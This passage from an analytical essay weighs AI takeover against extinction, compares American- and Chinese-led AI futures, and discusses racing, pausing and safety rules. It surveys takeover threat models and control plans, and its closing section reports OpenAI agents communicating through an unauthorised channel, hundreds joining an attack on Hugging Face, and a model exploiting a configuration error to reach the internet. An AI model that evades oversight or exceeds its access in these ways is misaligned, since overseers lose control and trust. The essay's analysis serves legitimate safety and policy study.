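Tyler John, an AI researcher and grantmaker, found this implausible when he discussed it with Riché in Tremlett's symposium, because he could influence what humans do with the future but not what aliens do. Riché answered that he was comparing the average value of human and alien futures, which doesn't depend on who can steer them. John then asked whether letting a misaligned AI loose would be much the same as letting aliens have the space. Riché thought the AI would be far worse, because an alien civilisation might succeed in aligning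 its own AI, whereas a misaligned AI is by definition one that its builders failed to align.

MacAskill's objection was harder to answer. If people can make Earth's future much better or much worse by what they do now, it isn't clear which version of that future Riché should treat as typical of aliens. MacAskill thought it made more sense to compare humanity's prospects with those of a civilisation picked at random, and humanity's might be quite a bit better or worse. Riché replied that this would matter little if people could change the value of the future by less than 1%. But in that case, there would also be little point in working to make the future better, as he recommended.

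Brauner and Grosse-Holz (2018), in *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive*, suggested one reason to expect humans to do better by human standards. What people would value after reflection probably depends partly on human brains and culture, so a civilisation descended from humans is more likely to share those values. This reduces a, but it also reduces t unless AIs learn those values from human writing. The comparison between extinction and takeover therefore depends on whether evolution on another planet or training on human data is more likely to produce good values. Greenblatt thinks evolution on another planet is more likely to, while the person he argued with thought training on human data was.

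MacAskill added that this line of argument could lower the value of preventing extinction by at most a factor of ten. Riché agreed, unless the universe is more crowded than his best guess. Finnveden gives smaller reductions. With his 64% figure, if aliens are half as valuable as Earth's civilisation, preventing extinction is worth 68% as much as it would be in a universe without aliens. If they are equally valuable, it is worth 36% as much.

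### Whether the first to arrive can keep the space

Finnveden's simulation assumes that whoever settles a galaxy first can hold it, though he noted that researchers disagree. Phil Torres expected civilisations to attack their neighbours for fear of being attacked first. Anders Sandberg suggested that defenders might be able to destroy everything worth taking, which would leave no reason to attack.

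If later arrivals could always push out the occupants, occupying a galaxy first would make little long-term difference. Misaligned AI would keep the 30% that no one else could reach and eventually lose the other 70%. If we ignore what happened before the others arrived and any damage from fighting, a takeover would be worth 0.3t + 0.7a and extinction would be worth 0.7a. The takeover would then be better whenever t was above 0, which is the same condition as in an empty universe. Fighting over galaxies could be very destructive, though, and enough damage would make extinction better again.

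The comparison also assumes that the AI expands. An AI that took over the Earth and stayed there would leave almost the whole region to others, so a takeover would be worth nearly the same as extinction. Riché suggested training early AI systems to prefer not to settle space, and removing the preference later if people manage to keep the systems correctable. With a = 0.5, this preference could raise the value of a takeover from 0.1 to about 0.35. But a training process that failed to give an AI its makers' other aims might fail to give it this one. And if the region would otherwise stay empty, an AI that stayed on Earth would waste whatever value it might have created elsewhere.

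### Why some people would prefer an empty future

All of this assumes that a takeover has some positive value. MacAskill noted in his 2023 comment that a misaligned AI that promotes suffering would be much worse than one that promotes something valueless. An empty region contains no suffering, so even a small chance of an AI that promotes suffering can make a takeover worse than an empty future, as in the earlier example of a future worth −50.

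Michael St Jules, an independent researcher who took part in the symposium, thinks that creating a miserable person does harm, but creating a happy one does no good for that person's sake. On this view, extinction is bad for the billions of people it kills, but the absence of future generations is no loss. A takeover that led to vast numbers of digital minds could make the future worse but not better, however happy most of them were.

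Mogensen argued that this view has an absurd consequence. In this slightly adjusted version of his example, four people may or may not exist, and a number shows how well each one's life goes.

| | Ann | Ben | Cat | Dan |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| World 1 | 5 | −2 | – | – |
| World 2 | 5 | – | 2 | 2 |
| World 3 | 5 | 2 | 2 | – |
| World 4 | 5 | −2 | 7 | – |

Worlds 2 and 3 seem equally good, since each has three people at the same levels of wellbeing. World 4 is better than World 3, because the same people exist and their total wellbeing is 10 instead of 9. So World 4 is also better than World 2. But World 4 differs from World 1 only by including Cat, who is happy. If adding a happy person doesn't make a world better, World 4 isn't better than World 1, and then World 2 can't be better than World 1 either, even though World 2 has Cat and Dan, who are happy, instead of Ben, whose life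 isn't worth living.

Another participant, Lukas Gloor, denied that World 4 is simply better than World 3. He thought it was better if those three people already existed or were certain to, but that someone planning an empty planet could reasonably choose either world. St Jules thought the example was a fairly compelling argument against a single ranking of outcomes that holds from every point of view, but he would give up such a ranking before he gave up the asymmetry between happiness and suffering. John rejected the asymmetry in ordinary cases and expected suffering to take up only a small part of future resources, but he admitted that a universe designed for pleasure left him fairly unmoved, while one designed for suffering sounded awful.

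Believing that an empty future would be better than some takeovers doesn't justify causing extinction, which would kill everyone alive based on very shaky estimates. Extinction also might not leave the future empty. If others would arrive later and a is −1, extinction is worth −0.7, which is worse than a takeover worth −0.5. Finnveden calculated that even if both Earth's civilisation and aliens would do more harm than good, it would be better for Earth's civilisation to settle the space as long as aliens would be more than about 1.4 times as bad.

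Nobody has much idea whether they would be. Anthony DiGiovanni, another writer Riché quotes, pointed out that humans are the only example of a species that might settle space, and that our record includes both growing concern for strangers and animals and the spread of factory farming. He thought so much uncertainty was arguably a reason to work on making future lives better rather than on raising or lowering the probability of extinction.

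## How American-led and Chinese-led futures would differ

If humans keep control of AI, the value of the future depends on which humans they are. The values in earlier examples, 0.8 for an American-led future and 0.625 for a Chinese-led one, were only illustrations, and few people have tried to estimate the gap. In *How good would a CCP-dominated AI future be?*, OscarD (2025) imagined the Chinese Communist Party (CCP) using AI to dominate the world. He works in AI governance, isn't American, and worried that he wanted the United States to win only because he has more friends there than in China. He concluded that an American lead would be better, but he expected most people in a world run by the CCP to live fairly well.

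### Daily life under a secure party

OscarD thought some common complaints about the party would matter less in the very long run. He argued that a government needs to rule harshly only if it fears losing power. If superintelligence made a successful revolt impossible and everyone knew it, the party could let people speak more freely and use tiny drones to stop the few who turned violent. Central planning might also work better, since a superintelligence could process information that only markets can handle today. He even discounted the persecution of Uyghurs and Tibetans, reasoning grimly that minorities would be a tiny share of a population of trillions, partly because the party might have assimilated them by force.

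A reader of Astral Codex Ten, writing from outside both countries, found some support for this in recent history. The Chinese Communist Party treats the average citizen much better than it did under Mao, and the reader thought this was in good part because surveillance and rising living standards have weakened the threats to its power.

But entrenched authoritarian governments have rarely relaxed their control, as OscarD acknowledged. Fear of losing power isn't their only motive, either. In *Why Should I Assume CCP AGI is Worse Than USG AGI?*, a 2025 LessWrong discussion, one participant pointed out that Xi Jinping keeps cracking down on "decadent" entertainment such as video games and boy bands, and tells young people that hardship builds character. A ruler who restricts people because he thinks it is good for them has no reason to stop once his power is secure.

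Commenters on OscarD's essay discussed how happy Chinese people are now. China scores 5.9 in the World Happiness Report, which ranks it 68th of 147 countries, compared with 6.0 for South Korea and 6.7 for Taiwan. One commenter cited a 2023 Ipsos survey in which China came first, but changed his mind when he learned that Ipsos had surveyed people only online, which leaves out much of the rural poor. It is hard to argue from these figures that party rule leaves most people miserable. But they come from a time when the government still needs its people to work, and AI could end that need.

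Some people in both discussions expected China to share the wealth from AI more equally than the United States would, because its ruling party is at least nominally communist, while American growth in recent decades has mostly benefited the rich. Others answered that Xi opposes what he calls "welfarism" and has preferred to fight downturns by investing in strategic industries, with little help for consumers. OscarD thought the party would probably provide for people it no longer needed, but wasn't sure. He would be more surprised if the American government left such people in poverty than if the party did.

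### Moral progress

OscarD objected to a Chinese-led future mainly because he thought it would miss most of the possible value. He thought the best futures might require values very different from today's, just as today's differ from those of a time when hardly anyone considered the interests of peasants, women or animals. It seemed to him that most such changes in recent centuries began in the West, and that open societies are better at taking strange new ideas seriously. Under the Chinese Communist Party, a few leaders would hold nearly all the power, and he doubted that Xi Jinping Thought was right about everything in morality. He blamed the system of government more than the culture, since Taiwan shares much of China's heritage and became a liberal democracy.

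Different chances of reaching the best feasible future could create a large gap in expected value between American-led and Chinese-led futures, even if daily life were equally pleasant in both. Suppose an ordinary future is worth 0.6 whoever leads it, and the best feasible future is worth 10. If the chance of reaching the best one is 10% under American leadership and 5% under Chinese leadership, the expected values are 1.54 and 1.07.

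Nobody knows whether those chances are even roughly right, and OscarD's evidence for a difference is thin. When a commenter asked for a source for his claim that moral philosophy is stronger in the West, he said it was largely an impression and that he finds Western analytic philosophy more useful. He noted that Americans give 1.44% of GDP to charity and Chinese people 0.03%, the lowest of 24 major countries, but he put little weight on this. One commenter said that many Chinese people see helping the needy as a job for families or the government, and that scandals have made others wary of charities. The commenter also mentioned Mohism, an ancient Chinese school of thought that resembles utilitarianism in judging actions by their consequences and stressing human equality. Another commenter thought China might switch to meat alternatives sooner than the United States, where they may be more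 of a political issue.

Another objection was that OscarD treated the party's current values as permanent. The outlook of China's leaders has changed enormously several times in the past century, and powerful AI might change it again, perhaps by giving people more time to discuss moral philosophy. OscarD replied that leaders could also use superintelligence to lock in their values, a danger in either country.

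### Support for eternal punishment

Wei Dai, a cryptographer who has long written about AI risk, pointed out that the moral ideas OscarD likes are more common in the West, but so is the belief that some people deserve eternal divine punishment. A ruler with that belief might tell an AI that served him faithfully to create a hell. Dai was torn between the two futures and thought he might slightly prefer the Chinese-led one, despite his family's history with the Chinese Communist Party.

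David Althaus, who had earlier written about malevolent rulers, replied with survey results that pointed the other way. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*, which he co-wrote, describes a survey of 3,082 adults in six countries. The researchers kept 1,084 respondents after excluding those who failed attention checks, admitted answering dishonestly or gave badly inconsistent answers. They counted respondents as supporting eternal punishment only if they agreed with a statement like those below, chose "forever" when asked how long the most evil people should suffer unbearable pain, and said that at least 1% of humanity deserved this.

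| Statement, shortened | US, UK and Pakistan | China, Saudi Arabia and Turkey |
| --- | --- | --- |
| If hell didn't exist, we should create it | 11–14% | 19–25% |
| We should have a system that makes deserving people suffer forever | 8–11% | 19–24% |
| I would create such a system if I could | 7–11% | 16–23% |

Althaus put the figures at about 16–19% in China and 10–14% in the United States. Religion doesn't explain the pattern, since most people in China and Britain are atheist or agnostic, while most people in Pakistan are Muslim.

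Dai suspected a mistake, because one of the survey's tables seemed to show that a quarter of Chinese respondents thought at least 58% of humanity deserved eternal pain. Althaus explained that the table included nearly everyone, even people who had failed the checks. A quarter of the Chinese respondents who passed put the share at 10% or more. Dai replied that if so many Chinese respondents had been careless, the ones who passed were probably less reliable too. Clare Harris, who analysed the data, answered that people clicking at random would rarely give all three answers, and that the result barely changed when she put the excluded respondents back in.

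Harris is right about random clicking. Three of the seven answers to each statement counted as agreement, "forever" was one of eleven durations, and almost any share of humanity was enough, so random answers would pass about 4% of the time. But "forever" was also the last option, so someone who agreed with everything and always chose the last option would pass every time. Her second point is less reassuring, because if the excluded people had answered at random, putting nearly 2,000 of them back should have roughly halved the result. It didn't, so many of them must have given the extreme answers, whether or not they meant them.

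Even an accurate survey of the public would reveal little about the people who might control superintelligence, particularly in China, where the public doesn't choose its leaders. The subject still matters because, if the chance of a future worth −10 were one percentage point higher under Chinese leadership, a Chinese-led future would be worth about 0.1 less, more than half of the gap between 0.8 and 0.625.

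### Which government would stop a dangerous AI

OscarD also expected a Chinese lead to make AI takeover more likely. He thought far fewer people in China deeply understood the danger. And since the United States is ahead, any Chinese lead would probably be narrow, with both countries racing too fast for careful safety work. But Beijing would probably have brought its AI projects under state control by then, so those projects might not be racing one another.

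In the LessWrong discussion, one participant asked where to find China's equivalents of the Western institutes that study extreme risks from AI, or of the employees who have resigned over safety. Another pointed to a 2024 report by Concordia AI, an organisation that studies AI safety in China. It shows that people there discuss the subject, sometimes including extinction risk, though much less prominently than in the United States. According to a commenter on OscarD's essay, the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said in a 2025 interview that he had met a member of China's Politburo who took AI takeover very seriously. Hinton thought China was more likely than the United States to act on it.

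A writer on LessWrong developed a similar idea in June 2026, after hearing an interview with Victor Shih, an expert on Chinese politics. The writer argued that the Chinese Communist Party is so preoccupied with keeping power that it would treat a superintelligence it couldn't control like an invading army. The more power-hungry someone thinks the party is, the more they can trust it to stop a rogue AI. Chinese officials are already closely involved in AI development, whereas the writer expected the US government to hesitate until a public outcry forced it to act. The writer thought a Chinese win wouldn't be much worse than an American one, but doubted that China would win.

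The writer offered two signs that China would put other goals ahead of speed. Chinese courts have protected workers replaced by AI, and China was turning away Nvidia's H200 chips even though the United States had lifted its ban on selling them.

The Hangzhou government's *Chinese court defends labor rights in new AI-replacement case* (2026) describes the best-known Chinese ruling on replacing workers with AI. A technology company gave the work of a quality supervisor named Zhou to AI, then offered him another job that would cut his monthly pay from 25,000 yuan (about $3,640) to 15,000. He refused, and the company dismissed him. The court ruled the dismissal unlawful. Chinese law lets employers end a contract after a major change in circumstances, such as a merger or relocation, but the court held that replacing someone with AI didn't qualify and that the pay cut made the new job an unreasonable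 offer. An arbitration panel in Beijing had made a similar decision about a worker who collected map data, on the grounds that the company had chosen to adopt AI and couldn't pass the risk on to its staff. Companies can still automate jobs under these rulings, but it becomes more expensive to dismiss the people who were doing them.

Michigan Public's *China's courts side with workers displaced by AI, but job anxiety persists* (2026) reports similar decisions in several cities and says that Chinese firms, encouraged by the country's top leaders, are adopting AI on a far larger scale than American ones. The New York Times' *Fired over AI, vindicated by court* (2026) reports that the government still mainly encourages companies to hold off on layoffs, and that insurance for workers who lose their jobs to AI is only a proposal. China's leaders seem to want AI used everywhere without mass unemployment,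 which is weak evidence that they would halt work on a powerful model.

China's refusal of American chips is also weak evidence of caution. It may slow Chinese laboratories for now, but the writer accepted that Beijing might believe it needs its own chip industry to win in the long run. Beijing is reportedly unwilling to slow down while it is behind, and Trump opposes anything that would "stifle" AI, so neither government has yet shown much readiness to stop.

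A government also has to find out about the danger in time. The writer, thinking of Chernobyl, worried that Chinese officials who noticed a problem would ignore it or fix it superficially, because nobody wants to be known as a troublemaker. China has punished people for speaking publicly about real problems, so a worried engineer there would have to tell the party privately and hope that someone listened, while an American engineer could go to the press. Someone in the earlier LessWrong discussion cited China's suppression of information about the origins of COVID as another reason to expect secrecy. Another participant replied that the two countries are equally opaque, since leading AI laboratories publish little wherever they are.

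Worse information could therefore cancel out a greater willingness to act. Suppose the Chinese government receives warnings about 40% of dangerous projects and acts on 70% of those warnings, while the American government receives warnings about 70% and acts on 40% of them. Each government would then stop 28% of dangerous projects.

Some people also fear that training Chinese models to repeat official falsehoods will make them better at deceiving their makers. The LessWrong writer looked for evidence and found none. In one comparison of open models, China's GLM-5 had the lowest rate of deception, at 14.5%. The only two American models, both from OpenAI, had rates of 47% and 59%. However, the tests measured how often models deceive, not how well they do it.

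### What other countries could expect

Tomás B., who started the LessWrong discussion, is neither American nor Chinese. He asked what his life would be like as a non-citizen under each system, and why he should assume the American one would be better. The elections, courts and free press usually cited in favor of the United States protect Americans much more than foreigners. The Astral Codex Ten reader doubted that the current American administration was committed, even in principle, to the rights of people in other countries.

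The historical record favours democracies, with some qualifications. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* attributes less than 3% of deaths from mass violence since 1800 to democracies and 60% to totalitarian governments, though democracies were rare for much of that time. It also notes that the United States backed coups against elected governments in Iran, Guatemala and Chile. An American in the LessWrong discussion thought that Americans at least argue about what they owe the rest of the world. "America First" is controversial among American intellectuals, while people this participant had met in China were usually puzzled that a country would have any other policy.

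World opinion doesn't favour either country. *China Edges Past U.S. in Global Approval Ratings* (Ray, Vigers and Ritter) reports Gallup's 2025 surveys of more than 130 countries. The median approval rating was 36% for China's leadership and 31% for America's. Net approval (approval minus disapproval) was −1 for China and −15 for the United States, and in 45% of countries more people disapproved than approved of each. The LessWrong writer cited the two negative scores as a sign that most people wouldn't be comfortable with either country winning. This may be true, but Gallup asked about current leaders, not about whom people would trust with superintelligence.

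Opinions of the United States also depend heavily on who is president. Approval reached 49% in 2009 under Barack Obama and fell to 30% in Donald Trump's first term, whereas China's ratings have changed fairly little. In NATO countries, approval of American leadership fell 14 points to 21% in 2025, according to Gallup's *US Leadership Approval*. A commenter on OscarD's essay expected American-led futures to vary more than Chinese-led ones, which might make the worst outcomes more likely under American leadership.

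Chinese critics of the party have more immediate fears. In the Effective Altruism Forum thread *May I join this diaspora dissent community lol*, a dissident who works on machine learning worried that advanced AI would be the most powerful tool of government ever made, and saw China's zero-COVID policy as an early example. When someone suggested in another thread, *What are the arguments that support China building AGI*, that China might be a better steward of AI than the United States, another commenter asked whether people in China could argue the opposite on a Chinese forum without fear. Americans' freedom to debate such questions is useful to foreigners too, who can try to persuade Americans to change what their government does.

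These differences matter more to other countries if the winner could dominate them. Sam Roggeveen, of the Lowy Institute in Australia, thinks it mattered a great deal that Nazi Germany didn't get the atomic bomb first. He is less sure that it made much difference who got it second, third or fourth during the Cold War. If AI is more like the Cold War case, the United States and China will influence other countries mainly through the AI systems they sell.

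In *Three Models of Sino-American Competition for the Soul of AI*, Drexel (2026) partly shares Jack Clark's fear that AI built in authoritarian countries would spread authoritarianism. Chinese rules require AI to "uphold core socialist values", and cities in poorer countries are already buying Chinese AI surveillance systems. But he doubts that a technology keeps the values of the country that invented it. American engineers designed the internet to resist central control, and China turned it into a tool for censorship and surveillance, with help from American companies. He thinks American AI may currently be weakening democracy more than strengthening it. If so, an American win wouldn't necessarily spread American freedoms to other countries.

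### Who would be in charge

Comparisons of the two countries usually start from their present institutions, which may not last. If the United States controlled superintelligence, whoever held office at the time would give the orders, though people often picture democracy in control. A commenter asked OscarD whether the United States would remain a liberal democracy after developing such powerful AI. He agreed that it might not, and that AI could speed up the decline, but he still preferred a country that might lose its democracy to one that is already autocratic.

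That is reasonable, but it makes the gap smaller. Suppose an American-led future is worth 0.8 if elections continue to constrain its leaders, and only 0.625, the same as a Chinese-led future, if they don't. If there is a 50% chance that elections do, it is worth about 0.71, which halves the gap. In the earlier example with a 30% risk of AI takeover, a strategy that made a Chinese win certain had to cut that risk by 23 percentage points to be worthwhile. With the smaller gap, the strategy would have to cut the risk by about 12 points.

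Elections might help even if they don't last forever. A participant in the LessWrong discussion thought Americans would get a couple of chances to change direction before anything became permanent, perhaps by voting for a basic income once AI had taken their jobs. But if AI develops so fast that someone could use superintelligence to secure power within a single presidential term, voters might never get the chance.

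A company might also end up in control. The same participant liked the politics of some American AI executives, such as Sam Altman of OpenAI, who supports a basic income, though their stated ideals might be a pose. Other people expect the government to take over first, just as no government would let a private company build the first nuclear bomb by itself. The line between companies and government is already blurred. Transformer notes that many of the Silicon Valley figures who have promoted the race with China stood together at the presidential inauguration. A commenter on *Contain and verify*, an essay by a former OpenAI researcher, warns that thinking in terms of the United States against China gives more power to people in each country with connections to the state.

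Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, argued that it shouldn't matter much whether a company, the American government or the Chinese Communist Party controls superintelligence. OscarD disagreed because he thought some of them were more likely than others to encourage moral reflection. Dai feared that nobody would control the West as a whole. Groups might break away with their own AI and vast computing power, perhaps in space, and run their colonies by whatever rules they liked. The pluralism OscarD valued could then protect some very cruel communities from outside interference.

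If power becomes concentrated, the character of a few individuals may matter more than their nationality. The researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt suggested asking how leaders would decide what to do, and whether they would try to become wiser if technology made it possible. OscarD thought superhuman advice might be enough, but admitted that the rulers might need wisdom of their own. Another commenter was more hopeful, because people in economic experiments often share money with strangers when they don't have to. But those experiments involve fairly small sums and don't test people who have won a struggle for absolute power.

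## How racing, slowing down and cooperating change the risk of takeover

The break-even rule also needs an estimate of how much a strategy changes the risk of AI takeover. The earlier examples used assumed reductions, often of ten percentage points. Achieving a reduction in practice depends on work that researchers finish before AI becomes too capable to control, such as testing models for hidden aims, securing the computers they run on and finding better ways to train them. This work takes staff, computing power and time. A developer far ahead of its rivals can pause for a few months to do it and still finish first, but one with a rival close behind might be overtaken.

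### What a lead can buy

In an example with invented numbers, an American developer leads a Chinese one, and the risk of takeover is 40% if whoever finishes first has done no extra safety work. A three-month pause for such work lowers the risk to 30%, but only if the developer that paused finishes first. The Chinese developer doesn't pause. As before, a future without a takeover is worth 0.8 under American leadership and 0.625 under Chinese leadership, and a takeover is worth 0.1.

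| American lead | American choice | Chance China finishes first | Takeover risk | Expected value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 months | Race | 10% | 40% | 0.510 |
| 4 months | Pause | 50% | 35% | 0.503 |
| 12 months | Race | 5% | 40% | 0.515 |
| 12 months | Pause | 10% | 31% | 0.573 |

With a four-month lead, pausing makes a takeover less likely but is slightly worse overall, because half the time a Chinese developer that has done no safety work gets there first. With a twelve-month lead, pausing is clearly better. If the leader races anyway, the extra eight months add only 0.005 to the expected value and leave the takeover risk at 40%. Chip controls and other policies that lengthen a lead therefore reduce takeover risk only if somebody then slows down.

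An agreement can have the same effect as a longer lead. If both sides pause for three months, the American lead is still four months, the takeover risk is 30% whoever wins, and the expected value is 0.578. This assumes that neither side cheats.

A country can also use a lead in computing power to slow down. It could match the computing power its rival uses to make AI more capable and put the rest into safety. Ryan Greenblatt thinks this would allow a moderate slowdown. However, once AI does most AI research, progress may be so fast that cutting the computing power behind it to a fifth or a tenth wouldn't delay it by many months. Greenblatt also thinks the most capable adversaries could easily steal a model from today's AI companies, which would wipe out the lead that the slowdown depends on.

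### Estimates of the effect

In a 2025 post, Greenblatt sorted plans for dealing with misaligned AI by how much political will they need. Plan A requires a strong international agreement that lets everybody slow down for years. Under plan B, the American government helps its companies gain a lead of a year or more to spend on safety. Under plan C, the leading company chooses on its own to spend a lead of some months on safety. Under plan D, the company's leaders aren't very worried, and a small group of employees does what it can with a little of the company's computing power. The less political will there is, the higher he puts the risk of takeover.

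He thought modest extra spending on safety might leave a risk of about 50%. Early in 2026, he put the risk at perhaps 20% in a case favourable to Anthropic, where it is three months ahead and uses the time to build more carefully. A lead of two or three years, used well, would lower the risk substantially, though he didn't expect that to happen. His overall estimate was around 40%.

A drop from 50% to 20% seems large for a three-month delay. Some of it probably comes from the kind of company involved, since a company willing to give up its lead is also likely to test its models more thoroughly and to stop when something looks wrong. Making a reluctant company wait three months might achieve much less. The figures are also one researcher's judgement and can't be tested by experiment.

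Greenblatt thinks most of the danger comes from systems far more capable than any human, which could arrive soon after AI takes over AI research. He doesn't think today's methods would control them. As he understands the companies' plans, they mainly hope that earlier AI systems will do enough safety research to improve those methods in time. If so, a month of delay helps most when AI can already do good safety research but isn't yet too dangerous to use. A leader that uses its whole lead to slow down earlier may have none left for that period.

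Even the lower estimates are high for a risk taken by choice. Another alignment researcher outlined a plan he associated with a 10–20% chance of AI takeover, and later called it objectively unacceptable. He said he had lost sight of how terrible those odds were, partly because he spent so much time arguing with people who thought the risk was far higher.

### If no affordable lead is long enough

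Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares AI developers to someone driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. Slowing to 50 km/h doesn't avert the danger, because the driver still can't see the edge, so the only sensible choice is to stop. On this view, a lead of a few months adds very little safety, however carefully the leader uses it.

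MIRI's governance team reached a similar conclusion by comparing what different strategies need to work. According to *We Need Breadth-First AI Safety Plans*, the team prefers an off switch and a halt because this strategy depends on the fewest conditions and could succeed in several ways. Using a lead to work on safety succeeds only if the leader has one, chooses to use it that way and solves alignment before it runs out.

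Someone this pessimistic can also favor a halt without expecting it to lower the risk much. Suppose the takeover risk is 95% if the United States races and wins. A halt would lower it to only 93%, and China would certainly lead afterwards. With the same values as before, racing has an expected value of 0.135 and halting 0.137. Humans keep control so rarely in either case that which country leads makes little difference, so even a two-point cut in risk outweighs China taking the lead.

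But Häggström's analogy has only one driver. If the United States stopped and China didn't, the 93% risk estimate would be too optimistic, because a Chinese developer could still cause a catastrophe for everyone. This is why most people who want to stop ask for a treaty. Pause AI, one of the most radical campaign groups, says it is mainly asking for an international pause that China would also join.

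### What safety rules would cost the American lead

Far more modest proposals would let developers continue if they follow some safety rules. Opponents often say that even these would help China win. In a November 2025 essay for Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander tried to calculate how much they would set the United States back. He considered California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and a proposed federal law. These would mostly require the largest companies to publish their safety policies, protect whistleblowers, and test whether their models could hack critical infrastructure or create biological weapons.

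He started with the cost of the tests. METR and Apollo Research, two nonprofits that already test models, have annual budgets of about $5 million and $15 million by his estimate. He allowed $25 million for a big company to do similar work, and guessed that training GPT-6 would cost at least $25 billion, so testing would add about 0.1%. People at AI laboratories told him that staff, complexity and delay would bring the total closer to 1%. He added roughly another 1% for rules requiring outside audits and verification of where chips are, which he expected campaigners to seek next.

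Alexander estimated that America had ten times as much computing power as China, which he equated with a lead of one to two years. If the rules make training 2% more expensive, an American model that could have been 10 times as big as China's best can still be about 9.8 times as big. If every doubling of computing power is worth the same amount of time, the added expense shortens America's lead by three to six days.

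The rules could cost far more than this, and small costs add up. Alexander considered what would happen if his estimate were ten times too low and there were ten such rules. If each one added 10%, training would cost twice as much and the American advantage would fall from ten times to five. That would be a serious loss, but selling chips to China could do more damage. He cited projections by the Institute for Progress, a think tank, that in 2026 the United States would add 31 times as much computing power as China if nobody smuggled chips, and 10 times as much if smuggling continued at its usual rate. Allowing advanced chip exports could cut the advantage to about two times. David Sacks opposed safety rules and said that every month counted, but he also worked to loosen the controls on chips.

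Some safety rules might even lengthen the lead. SB 53 requires companies to report how they protect unreleased models from theft, and chips that reveal their location would be harder to smuggle. Alexander was more worried about laws regulating those who use AI, such as Colorado's 2024 act, which makes schools, hospitals and businesses check every year whether their AI discriminates. China hopes to win by adopting AI faster, and a comparison of computing power doesn't measure how much such laws slow adoption.

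It also doesn't fully measure delay, since a company that has to wait six weeks for test results loses six weeks no matter how many chips it owns. A bigger limitation is that these rules are a light burden because they demand so little. Publishing a policy and testing for weapons knowledge takes much less effort than the months of alignment work in Greenblatt's estimates. Alexander makes a good case that modest rules wouldn't set the United States back much, but that doesn't settle whether the same is true of enough safety work to prevent a takeover.

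He accepted that stronger rules might one day slow American AI substantially, perhaps in the 2030s, when China had enough chips of its own. Serious proposals for such rules came much sooner, and within about a year Amodei was calling for a law to block the training of models above certain capability levels until safety caught up.

### The American lead in late 2026

A lead of about six and a half months is short given the American advantage in computing power, which 80,000 Hours put at roughly 16 times China's in December 2026. By Alexander's conversion, that advantage should give a lead of 14 to 29 months. Copying probably explains much of the difference. ChinaTalk compares Chinese laboratories to cyclists who save energy by riding close behind the leader. The laboratories can train on the outputs of American models, adopt methods that American companies have already proven, and buy the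 same specialised training data more cheaply. They also benefit from spying and smuggling. ChinaTalk estimates that without any of this the gap would be 13 to 14 months, close to the bottom of Alexander's range.

Giving up chips would shorten the American lead less than it might seem, because each step up in capability takes a multiple of the computing power of the last. By Alexander's conversion, halving American computing power would shorten the lead by four to seven months if China kept its pace. That is most of the current lead, but Chinese laboratories would also have less American work to copy, so the loss should be smaller.

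Estimates of the gap depend on the measure. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat*, reports that it could grow to nine months as export controls tighten and American companies crack down on the unauthorised use of their models' outputs. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) puts the difference in performance at around 3%, the lowest on record. China Daily is a state newspaper and has a reason to choose a flattering measure, but both figures could be right, because the last few points on a nearly solved test can take months to gain.

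A one-month lead also represents more progress than it used to. METR estimated in autumn 2026 that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, mostly because of help from AI. At that rate, a six-month lead represents about as much new capability as a twelve-month lead did before. If the trend continues, a rival only months behind could have much weaker AI, and the leader would have less time to check each new model before the next one.

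### Amodei's extra year or two

In September 2026, Amodei argued that slowing down could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong if developers gained "even an extra year or two" before AI became critically capable and used it to improve alignment. The July attack on Hugging Face and AI's growing role in its own development had alarmed him equally. He worried that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable swarm of agents could use a network of hijacked computers to take over the whole internet.

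Amodei thought that pausing in 2023 would have made little sense because the models of that time couldn't plan or deceive well enough to be worth studying. It would have been like investigating human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He said current models offer almost endless insight into how to build AI well and how it goes wrong. Greenblatt had already criticised an earlier Amodei essay for relying too much on evidence from current models. If AI-driven research packs many years of progress into one, the resulting systems may work quite differently, and studying today's models might reveal little about them. Researchers who used the extra time now would still learn something, but less than Amodei hopes.

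Amodei wants to stay ahead of China, but he later put the American lead at rarely more than 6 to 12 months. Taking an extra year or two without falling behind therefore requires China to slow down too, or the lead to grow. To widen the lead, he backed tighter chip controls and better protection against model theft, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. Anthropic hoped such measures would secure a lead of 12 to 24 months, which would be just enough for the extra year or two if the United States was willing to use all of it.

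Qian doubts that it would be. American policy seems to be based on the implicit view that, for a lead, "the larger, the better". One way to enlarge the lead is to develop American AI faster, including by having AI improve itself, the process Amodei most wants to slow. A country that tried to gain time for safety this way could bring the danger closer before gaining that time.

*On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, argues that the American lead over China is larger than Amodei thinks, especially if the question is whether China would go on to advance the frontier by itself. Mowshowitz considers the worry about China manageable and is more troubled by Amodei's belief that companies can build AI safely if they are careful enough. Amodei promises to stop if he concludes that they can't, but Mowshowitz found no explanation of why Amodei believes they can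 or how he would discover that he was wrong.

A single company also can't use the lead over China to slow down on its own. American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so if one stops alone, another American company will probably pass it long before a Chinese one does. Amodei therefore proposes that companies in democratic countries agree on common standards and limits, which he says will need government help because some kinds of coordination are legally difficult. The companies would also have to let outside evaluators work inside them to check compliance. He turns to China only after that, with attempts at an international agreement.

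Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed that the industry needed to slow down. But Trump rejected a slowdown, and Beijing called the proposal a "Cold War playbook", according to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic gave up in 2026

The two leading American companies slowed down in 2026, though only for days or weeks. The most serious of the incidents that prompted this was the July attack on Hugging Face. Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026) cites METR's finding that about 1,200 of OpenAI's agents communicated through an unauthorised channel and about 700 took part in the attack. In September, another OpenAI model exploited a configuration error to get limited internet access, and the company paused training of its most capable models.

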